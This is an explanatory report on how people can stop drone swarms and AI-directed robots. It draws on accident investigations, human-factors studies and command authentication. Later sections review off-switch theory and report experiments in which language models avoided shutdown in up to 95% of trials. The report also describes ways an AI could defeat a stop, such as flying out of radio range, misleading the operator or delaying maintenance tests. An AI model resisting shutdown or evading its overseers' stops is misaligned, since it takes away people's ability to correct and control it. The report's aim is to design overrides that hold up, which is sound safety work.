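Swarms are harder to contain because they accumulate flight hours quickly. In comments on a draft EASA text, the aerospace company Safran cites a baseline of one loss of control per 100 flight hours for the second-lowest of the six levels. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement. At that rate, a swarm of 100 drones would lose control of one drone an hour on average. If the termination system works 99% of the time, one drone would escape in every 100 hour-long swarm flights, on average. If the same interference causes the loss of control and blocks the termination command, the 99% figure no longer applies, and many drones could leave the area at once.

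## Can a person notice, decide and act in time?

Even if a stop command can reach every machine, a person must first notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and choose between responses that may each do harm. The most detailed evidence of how people handle this with a large swarm comes from an accident.

### 500 drones over Melbourne

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a pilot and copilot launched 500 light-show drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), 427 of the drones ended up in the harbour. The drones followed preloaded flight paths and used no AI, but the pilot, like anyone supervising an AI-directed swarm, had one screen for hundreds of machines and no time to deal with them individually.

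| Time after the launch command | Event |
|---|---|
| about 25 s | 45 drones show faults for being out of position |
| 56 s | The swarm starts moving out over the water |
| 88 s | The pilot's first hold command fails |
| 93 s | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 100 s | The pilot notices one drone flying away |
| 135 to 155 s | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

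The cause was wind stronger than the 8 metres per second for which the manufacturer had rated the drones. The crew measured 7 at ground level 13 minutes before launch, and the pilot remarked that they had not tested the wind at show height, where it later reached 18.5. A readout in the corner of the control screen showed the wind acting on the drones, and the reading passed the limit within half a minute of the launch command. Neither pilot knew about the readout. A software update had added it a few months earlier, and it gave no sound or flash when the wind exceeded the limit.

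The pilot saw a growing list of faults. The software coded them red if the pilot had to act, orange if the drone would return by itself, and blue if the pilot only had to keep watch. A drone out of position was coded blue, which is sensible when one drone drifts a metre. At the worst moment, 397 drones were out of position at once, a sign that the whole swarm was in trouble, but the screen still gave each drone its own box. An open status window also covered the map of the drones' positions.

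The first hold command failed because the pilot hadn't selected any drones to receive it. The second one worked, 68 seconds after the first position faults. For the first 31 of those seconds, the swarm was still stacked above the launch site.

The pilot was overloaded before take-off. A boat's mast blocked the planned route, and moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although the ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five. The copilot was out of practice, so the pilot also dealt with the client and the support crew. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch.

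The pilot had also flown more than 30 shows without an incident, but by the rule of three, 30 shows without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 10% per show.

### An order the drones could not carry out

The drones received the hold command but could not hold their position. Their motors ran at full throttle and some drones tilted as far as 53 degrees, which left too little lift to stay up. Most sank into the harbour while the screen still listed them in hold mode. The listing showed which command each drone had accepted, but the pilot could easily have mistaken it for proof that the drone was safe.

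The alternatives were poor. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and flew as little as 1.5 metres apart, so ordering all of them back to the launch site would probably have caused many collisions. A kill switch on a handheld controller could stop the motors of one drone or all of them, if the crew had linked the controller to those drones. The copilot used it on the drone that was flying away, but using it on the whole swarm would have put every drone in the water.

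Losing the swarm was acceptable only because nobody was underneath. But the crew had left only 47 to 54 metres between the drones' permitted area and a public jetty, while the company's own table required 70 metres for a show at that height. The ATSB calculated that containing drones at full speed in twice the permitted wind would have taken more than 100 metres.

The ATSB is investigating another drone show, over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, in which 89 drones hit the water or the ground. It has not yet published a cause.

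A show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 lost fewer drones, but some collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. In their preliminary report, US investigators described two errors made before take-off. The show's position was slightly rotated, and the final flight data had not reached every drone. The safest time to stop the show was during the ground checks. Once drones are colliding near an audience, cutting power to the rest could drop more of them on people.

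### One commander and about a hundred vehicles

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker answer with an emphatic yes. Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. In November 2021, two people took turns commanding a mixed swarm of drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the real vehicles. On the main test days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones on most shifts.

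The commander gave orders such as "survey this building", and the software usually chose which vehicles went. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload.

That average includes some long periods of overload. On the day that officials visited, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were above the threshold. Later in the same shift, the commander was overloaded continuously for 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The Docklands swarm went from launch to mass loss of contact in 2 minutes and 15 seconds, so an emergency of that kind could begin and end during a single period of overload.

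The workload figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the estimate came from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week.

The commander had help keeping the swarm safe. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, other team members swapped batteries, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. Adams and colleagues measured workload during ordinary missions, but not how quickly a commander could recognise a dangerous vehicle and stop it, which an override requires.

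On one OFFSET shift, the wind was gusting to 28 miles per hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in, so they planned to send up two drones before risking the rest. The Docklands company's wind plan allowed a similar test flight, but the Docklands pilot did not know that. The OFFSET shift also exposed a weakness of controlling everything through one screen. The headset's software crashed as the commander was preparing the test flight, and the commander could not stop a vehicle through it until it restarted.

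### When an early command makes things worse

Vehicles in the OFFSET swarm often blocked one another after a mass launch. The commander normally waited, because most vehicles found a way round by themselves. On a day when visitors were watching, the commander gave orders sooner to get the swarm moving. Adams and colleagues link the first overloads that day to those extra orders.

This is an example of neglect benevolence, but an operator who can't see a swarm settling may still intervene too early. Saffre and colleagues describe a drone flying east at 10 metres per second that receives an order to go north. It needs one second to stop and another to reach full speed in the new direction. An operator who checks after one second sees a motionless drone and may conclude that the order failed. In a swarm that relays its messages, the operator may also send a second order before the first has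 reached the far side, so some drones reverse a turn that others have yet to begin.

The Docklands company applied the same reasoning in its rule that pilots leave an out-of-position drone alone unless it kept moving further from its planned position. Waiting suits steering but uses up the time available for an emergency stop. If an operator gives a swarm ten seconds to settle, a drone moving at 10 metres per second flies another 100 metres. Emergency stops should therefore work at any moment, including halfway through another manoeuvre, without the drones first having to agree on a new formation.

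### Taking over from a machine that usually works

The largest body of research on sudden handovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they need help. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to make their first input. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

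Those times end when the driver first brakes or steers, whether or not that was the right response. A driver also handles only one vehicle and can see the road it is on. A swarm operator also has to find the right machine, so the two-second reaction time in the European drone guidance looks optimistic for a swarm.

Drivers in these experiments usually get a warning. If the machine gives none, people are much less likely to act, because they tend to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that pointed out problems. Students with the aid overlooked about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, even though their instruments showed them. Students without the aid overlooked about 3%.

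People can also act on a false alarm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a track their system had classified as a missile diving at their radar. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and could have prevented the shootdown by holding fire. They had little information from outside their own unit to check the computer's classification against.

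A US Defense Science Board review found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. The crew had a minute, twenty times the average takeover time in a car, so their reaction speed was less of a problem than their lack of independent evidence.

Swarm operators also depend on the system they supervise. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of human-swarm teams in disaster response, Longo (2026) stresses that operators see information the system has already filtered, scored and ranked. This is one reason why a person's presence does not amount to meaningful human control. Longo warns that the operator still tends to get the blame when something fails.

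### Two 2026 experiments on steering

New swarm interfaces make ordinary control easier, but their developers have mostly tested steering. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets users invent their own hand gestures and describe in plain words what the robots should do in response. A language model writes the code that links each gesture to a behaviour, and users can ask it to change that code while the robots are running. The model does not recognise the gestures or send commands to the robots itself. Operators used the system to steer 50 simulated robots through a maze and split them into two groups.

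In a separate test of 41 gestures by four people, the system recognised 619 of 656 attempts, or 94%. It recognised 99% of simple one-handed swipes but only 87% of shapes drawn with both hands. A stop gesture would therefore fail about once in 128 attempts if it were a swipe, and about once in seven or eight if it were a two-handed shape. The user also has to close their fist to mark the end of a gesture, so the system can't respond to a half-finished one. These results are good for steering, but a button is more suitable for an emergency stop.

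Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, studied how people judge swarms. In the first experiment, 90 observers watched videos of ten simulated robots searching for a target, and each rated 15 of the 125 versions. In the second, 16 people each steered one robot in rounds of up to a minute while the other nine ran by themselves. Observers rated robots that kept further apart as more competent. When choosing robots as teammates, observers gave six to eight times as much weight to how friendly and competent they seemed as to how fast the robots finished.

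Participants in that experiment did not have to detect a fault. But if people judge a swarm mainly by how its movement looks, an operator's impression is weak evidence that the swarm is working properly.

Saffre and colleagues cite an older study that comes closer to an emergency. Operators used a display designed to show the physical limits on what a swarm can do, and they resolved failures during the mission, including some that no fixed procedure covered. However, repairing a mission generally allows more time than preventing an injury.

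Another option is to make the swarm itself easier to supervise. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) recommends central control for dangerous missions because it is hard for an operator to follow and correct, in real time, behaviour that emerges from many separate machines. For decentralised swarms, the paper considers it more realistic to set limits beforehand or review actions afterwards. Its comparison is based on published studies, not a new experiment. Central control also doesn't guarantee that a person will intervene in time. The Docklands swarm had a single control station with a command for every drone, and the pilot still acted too late.

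### One faulty drone or the whole group

An operator who sees a drone misbehaving often can't tell which drone in the swarm it is. Suppose one drone in a swarm of 100 is drifting towards a crowd 60 metres away at 5 metres per second and will arrive in 12 seconds. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice, 15 to find its number on the screen and 1 to stop it, which is 7 seconds too late. Stopping all 100 takes 4 seconds, because the operator can skip the search.

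Whether it is wise to stop all the drones depends on what the stop does. If they can hover safely, stopping them delays the mission by a few seconds. Any drone still moving after a general hold is probably the faulty one, and the operator can then cut power to that drone alone. The Docklands crew worked in this order, though by then the wind had made hovering impossible.

If the stop makes every drone fall, the danger grows with the size of the swarm:

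chance that at least one drone hits somebody = 1 − (1 − chance per drone)^number of drones

Assume that each drone has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone when it loses power and falls. If the operator cuts the power to 100 drones, the chance that at least one person is hit is 9.5%. That risk is high, but it may be better than letting one drone fly into a packed crowd. With 1,000 drones, the chance rises to 63%, which would be much harder to justify. If the operator can tell roughly where the faulty drone is and stop only the ten drones in that part of the sky, the chance is 1%.

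The operator should not have to do this arithmetic during the flight. The flight planner can decide in advance which response to use over water, over an empty field or near an audience.

### Why rare emergencies are hard to study

Volunteers in an experiment expect something to happen. If a one-hour session contains four faults and real operators meet one fault in 1,000 hours, faults are 4,000 times as common in the laboratory. The volunteers stay more alert than all but a few people could through months of uneventful flights. They also react faster after the first fault, as drivers do, so averages over repeated trials overstate how prepared people would be for their only real emergency.

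To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1% of genuine surprises, a researcher would need about 300 surprises in a row without a miss. Each person can be fully surprised only once, so the experiment would need about 300 trained operators, whereas the OFFSET study had two.

Experimenters also can't reproduce the fear of killing somebody, and they rarely recreate the pressure from a client who has paid for a show. The OFFSET visitors' day hints at how much such pressure matters. The commander rated their own stress at the top of the scale before the shift began, although the visitors were only there to watch.

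Accident reports show people under real pressure, but they leave out successful interventions. An operator who stops a swarm in time may have nothing to report, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the Docklands, Orlando and Patriot cases.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported improvement to the operator's screen is an alarm that sounds when something important changes. The ATSB recommended one for excessive wind, and the manufacturer said it was technically possible and under consideration. The Docklands pilot said they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind reading. They said this in hindsight, but the driving experiments also found that people respond sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone.

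The software should group many similar faults into one alarm. At Docklands, 9% of the swarm was out of position about 25 seconds after the launch command. An alarm set to sound at 5% would have warned the pilot at least 31 seconds before the drones moved over the water. An interlock could also have blocked that move until the faults cleared, without anyone having to react. The threshold would need testing on ordinary shows, because pilots soon ignore an alarm that sounds on every windy night.

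There is less evidence for stops that apply to only part of a swarm. The OFFSET interface grouped vehicles by task, and the commander could end a task from a side panel. Commanders used these groups throughout the exercise, which suggests that people can work with them, but Adams and colleagues did not test them in an emergency. At Docklands, the first hold command failed because the operator had to select drones before sending it. An emergency control should apply to the whole swarm unless the operator deliberately narrows it.

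Moving more slowly near people has the firmest support because it follows from physics. If the operator takes 3 seconds to respond and the drone brakes at 10 metres per second squared, as in Saffre and colleagues' example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 35 metres before it stops. The distance falls to about 16 metres at 5 metres per second and about 6 metres at 2 metres per second. The kidney-surgery robot's slow cutting serves the same purpose. Lower speed helps only while the machine can still control its movement, and the Docklands drones could not.

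Drills help most when the emergency resembles the one people have practised. The Docklands crew reviewed their emergency procedures just before launch. If a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot was to order it back, then try to fly it by hand, then put it in the water. But up to ten drones reported that failure, and the pilot, who had never seen more than one such failure at a time, tried to bring them back individually. A useful drill would include a fault that affects half the swarm and require the crew to decide within seconds whether to save the drones or give them up.

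The company's changes after the accident mostly give its pilots fewer decisions to make in the air. Two pilots approved by the regulator now run every show, and nobody may distract them in the minutes before launch. They send up single drones to measure the wind at show height, and the launch sequence has several fixed points where they must decide whether to continue.

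## Can the override be misused or defeated?

A command that lets an operator stop a hundred drones within a second would let an intruder do the same. Extra checks on who sent the command protect the fleet, but each one can also block the operator in an emergency.

### Who may send a stop

The US Army's one-byte kill commands carry no proof of who sent them, so any protection against forged commands has to come from the radio's settings. Marshall and Everson report that the radio is rated for 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight, so a fence around the test range does not block signals from transmitters outside it.

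The usual defence is a message authentication code, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The drone holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the numbers differ. A counter in each message lets the drone reject a recording of an earlier one.

An eight-byte code and a four-byte counter add 96 bits to the message. On a slow radio link that carries 10,000 bits a second, they take about a hundredth of a second to send. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 20 centimetres in that time. A random guess at the code would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

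Mismatched keys are a bigger problem than the delay. If each drone has a 1% chance of carrying an outdated key, there is a 63% chance that at least one drone in a swarm of 100 will reject a genuine stop command. Protecting the heartbeat with the same key would reveal the mismatch before take-off and prevent an intruder from forging a "continue" signal after the operator has switched the transmitter off. The operator should also enter any password before take-off, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres during a ten-second login.

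The EU's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It leaves the method to the manufacturer.

Anyone nearby can press a stop button on the machine itself. On a pavement delivery robot, that lets a bystander free a trapped coat, but it also lets pranksters interrupt deliveries. If pranksters stopped each of 1,000 robots for five minutes a week, the fleet would lose about 83 of its 40,000 weekly working hours. That loss is worth accepting if the button prevents even an occasional serious injury. An outside button is harder to justify on a driverless car, because a stranger could use it to trap the passenger, or on a weapon, because an enemy could use it to disable the weapon.

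It makes sense to require stronger proof of authority for commands with wider effects. Anyone can be allowed to press a button that stops one slow robot, but a radio command that stops the whole fleet needs authentication. Restarting a machine should require more proof than stopping it if the machine is safe when stopped.

### When the maker holds the switch

Manufacturers can sometimes disable machines they have already sold. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken almost $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol but could not use it because it had been locked remotely. Whoever controls such a lock could also use it against a lawful owner.

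Some trains that Newag made for Polish operators would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. Security researchers hired by one workshop said in 2023 that they had found code that locked trains under certain conditions, including a stay at a competitor's premises. Newag denied responsibility. The alleged locks were already in the trains' software, so cutting the trains off from the internet would not have removed them.

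A maker can also disable a machine by going out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, which made the Moxie companion robot for children, warned customers that the robots would stop working when its cloud service closed. It later offered a way to run them from a local computer.

Remote access improves safety because a maker that discovers a dangerous fault can act before every owner has read the recall notice. However, someone who stole one set of the maker's credentials could stop every machine of that model. A reasonable compromise would let the maker block the next start but not interrupt a machine in motion. The owner's stop control should work without the maker's servers, and the owner should be able to see who has used the remote access.

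### The off-switch game

An AI system could also interfere with its own off switch, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. It would not need a survival instinct to do this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when software that maximises an objective would still leave the switch working.

In one game-theory model of an off switch, a robot has a plan but does not know exactly how much the plan is worth to a person. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the value to the person, and being off counts as zero.

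Suppose the plan is to throw away some boxes. This scores 10 points if they contain rubbish and loses 20 if they contain stock. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the boxes are rubbish | Acting at once | Waiting for a careful person | Waiting for an error-prone person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
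| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the robot is 70% confident that its plan is good, acting at once has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. Waiting for a person to decide has an expected score of 7, because a careful person allows a good plan and blocks a bad one. The robot's expected score is therefore 6 points higher if it doesn't disable its off switch.

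But this gain disappears as the robot becomes certain. With a careful person, it falls to 0.2 points at 99% confidence and to zero at 100%. With the error-prone person, the robot does better by bypassing the switch once its confidence passes about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this can be the right result. Their example is a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

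When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their general result is, in words:

gain from waiting = variance of the robot's estimate × how closely the person's choices track the plan's value − size of the expected value × chance that the person reverses the robot's choice

A designer could increase the gain by making the robot less certain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then do its job less well, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

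### When the robot's objective is wrong

A programming error can make a robot confident about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its objective. One of its plans is equally likely to gain 2 points or lose 50. With the sign error, the robot scores the loss as a gain of 54, so it carries out the plan and ignores an instruction to shut down.

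The faulty robot and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which loses the person 2.5 points on average. Nothing else in the example can gain them more than 2 points, so they can expect a net loss regardless of the instructions they give.

The result changes if the robot can't refuse a stop command. The person first orders a safe alternative worth 1 point. A working robot obeys, but a faulty one starts the risky plan, which reveals the fault. The person then stops it, and the outcome is worth 0 points. The average is 0.9 points.

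A stop works only while the robot can't avoid the situations in which it applies. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down unnecessarily. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, and then even a tiny advantage, such as a use for the switch's parts, can lead it to dismantle the switch. The reward also doesn't ensure that any machines the robot builds will have a working stop.

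Carey therefore argues for systems whose shutdown depends on as few assumptions as possible, such as only that one small verified module works correctly. Machine-safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about relays, without assuming that the machine had an objective.

### Training a robot that people interrupt

A robot can learn to avoid interruptions even if its objective is correct. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Outdoor trips therefore average 0.5 points, less than sorting indoors, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

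Recording a stop as a failure has the same effect. As *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out, if shutdown scores zero and the robot expects to gain points by continuing, it can raise its score by preventing the shutdown. If it expects to lose points, it can do better by switching itself off.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, not an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best action available next. A forced stop does not lower that score, because Q-learning uses the best next action even if the robot was not allowed to take it.

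Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next. If the best action is worth 1, a stop is worth 0 and people interrupt the robot half the time, Sarsa learns an average of 0.5, while Q-learning learns 1. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly, can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that policy-gradient methods, a type of policy search, are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple modification sometimes helps. This matters in practice because engineers commonly use such methods to train walking robots.

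The proof also requires the robot to explore every situation, so during training it must sometimes carry on after a person has pressed the stop button. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its adjustable constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers that share, but never to zero. This kind of training is therefore better suited to a simulator, or to a robot with a separate hardware stop that always works.

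Deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data can also bias what the robot learns. If people stop it whenever somebody walks too close, the remaining data contain only attempts in which nobody did. It is better to penalise coming dangerously close to a person and give the button press no score.

A robot trained to act as if nobody will interrupt it again may also be badly prepared for a planned stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down at 2 a.m. every night and should finish or secure its work first, but they leave this case unsolved.

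When robots learn as a group, interrupting them may change the joint behaviour they learn, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If people often stop one drone near a building, for instance, its neighbours might learn to avoid that drone or the building, even though nobody has stopped them.

### How strong the evidence of resistance is

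AI-directed robots have in tests interfered with stops implemented in software. Most of the published measurements, however, concern language models working on a computer.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the most comprehensive of these studies, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

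Thorstad does not think these results show that future AI will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The study used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and the persistent resistance came mostly from one model. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained either how to shut down or why.

He also questions the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because a machine may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Some proposed solutions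 drop that assumption by giving the agent a preference against tampering.

These are good reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophe, but a robot's designer needs to meet a stricter standard. For safety functions that are rarely needed, IEC 61508 requires fewer than 1 failure in 10 uses at its lowest level and fewer than 1 in 100 at the next. A stop that failed 2% of the time would meet only the lowest. A failed stop also poses much the same danger to a person in the robot's path whether the software resisted the command or misinterpreted it.

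### Keeping the AI away from its stop

The AI should have no write access to the stop, so that it can't change the stop's program, settings or keys, or operate the reset. It should also have no control over the stop's power, and its computer must not be able to drain the stop's battery. The stop command must not pass through the AI or any program that the AI can delay or edit.

A robot can also physically tamper with the override if its arm can reach a cable or relay box, so the designer should put these parts out of reach and make opening the box trigger a stop.

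An AI can still avoid a stop that is separate from it, as in Carey's example. A drone could fly behind a hill, out of range of the kill command, perhaps only because the route is shorter. A rule that lands the drone when the heartbeat signal stops would remove the advantage of going out of range.

An operator can also fail to order a stop because the AI shows them wrong or incomplete information, even if the stop circuit is intact. The operator therefore needs at least one camera or position sensor whose data do not pass through the AI.

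### When AI designs or maintains the hardware

Separation is harder to guarantee if an AI system has helped build the stop. An engineer can check a relay circuit with a dozen parts by comparing the drawing with the finished board, then cutting each wire in turn and confirming that the motors lose power. A chip with millions of logic elements can pass every ordinary test and still behave differently in a rare case that nobody tried. An AI-designed stop should therefore be simple enough for people to check without relying on the same AI.

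The rules in a programmable chip, such as the one Borghoff and colleagues propose for coordinating groups of machines, can be changed even after the chip passes a good initial check. Any system that can load a new configuration can change those rules, so only people should have permission to load one. An earlier design by Borghoff and colleagues used analogue circuits to veto dangerous motor commands. These circuits have the advantage of containing no program to rewrite.

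Maintenance gives an AI system influence over the stop without any access to its electronics, because a hidden fault can last until the next test. For a low failure rate, engineers estimate:

average chance that the stop fails when needed ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If an override has an average of one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year, the chance that it won't work when needed is about 0.4%. If a scheduling program extends the time between tests to five years, the chance rises to about 2.2%. The program might do this simply because its objective rewards keeping the robots at work. People should therefore set fixed test dates, and an interlock could prevent a robot from starting when a test is overdue.

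A scheduler can also weaken an override by giving one operator too many robots to watch, sending robots where the radio link is poor, or handing a job to another machine that has no independent stop. The scheduler should not control the limits on staffing, radio coverage and eligible machines, for the same reason that it should not control the test dates.

### What researchers list as unsolved

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable off-switches among the open problems. The difficulties it names include shutting down systems that are spread over many computers and handing over tasks such as driving to another system after the shutdown.

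Ashby's law, a principle from control theory, holds that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the system it controls if it is to guarantee safety. This is less of a problem for a power switch, because a relay can cut power to a very complicated robot arm without any model of how the arm works. But a system that has to bring a driverless car out of traffic must handle much of the complexity that the AI was handling.

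Song and colleagues call for research on isolating a compromised component in an emergency while keeping critical functions running. They also want ways to verify that emergency measures withstand both human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI. They say it remains theoretically difficult to ensure that an AI system pursuing goals has no incentive to interfere with being shut down or having those goals changed.
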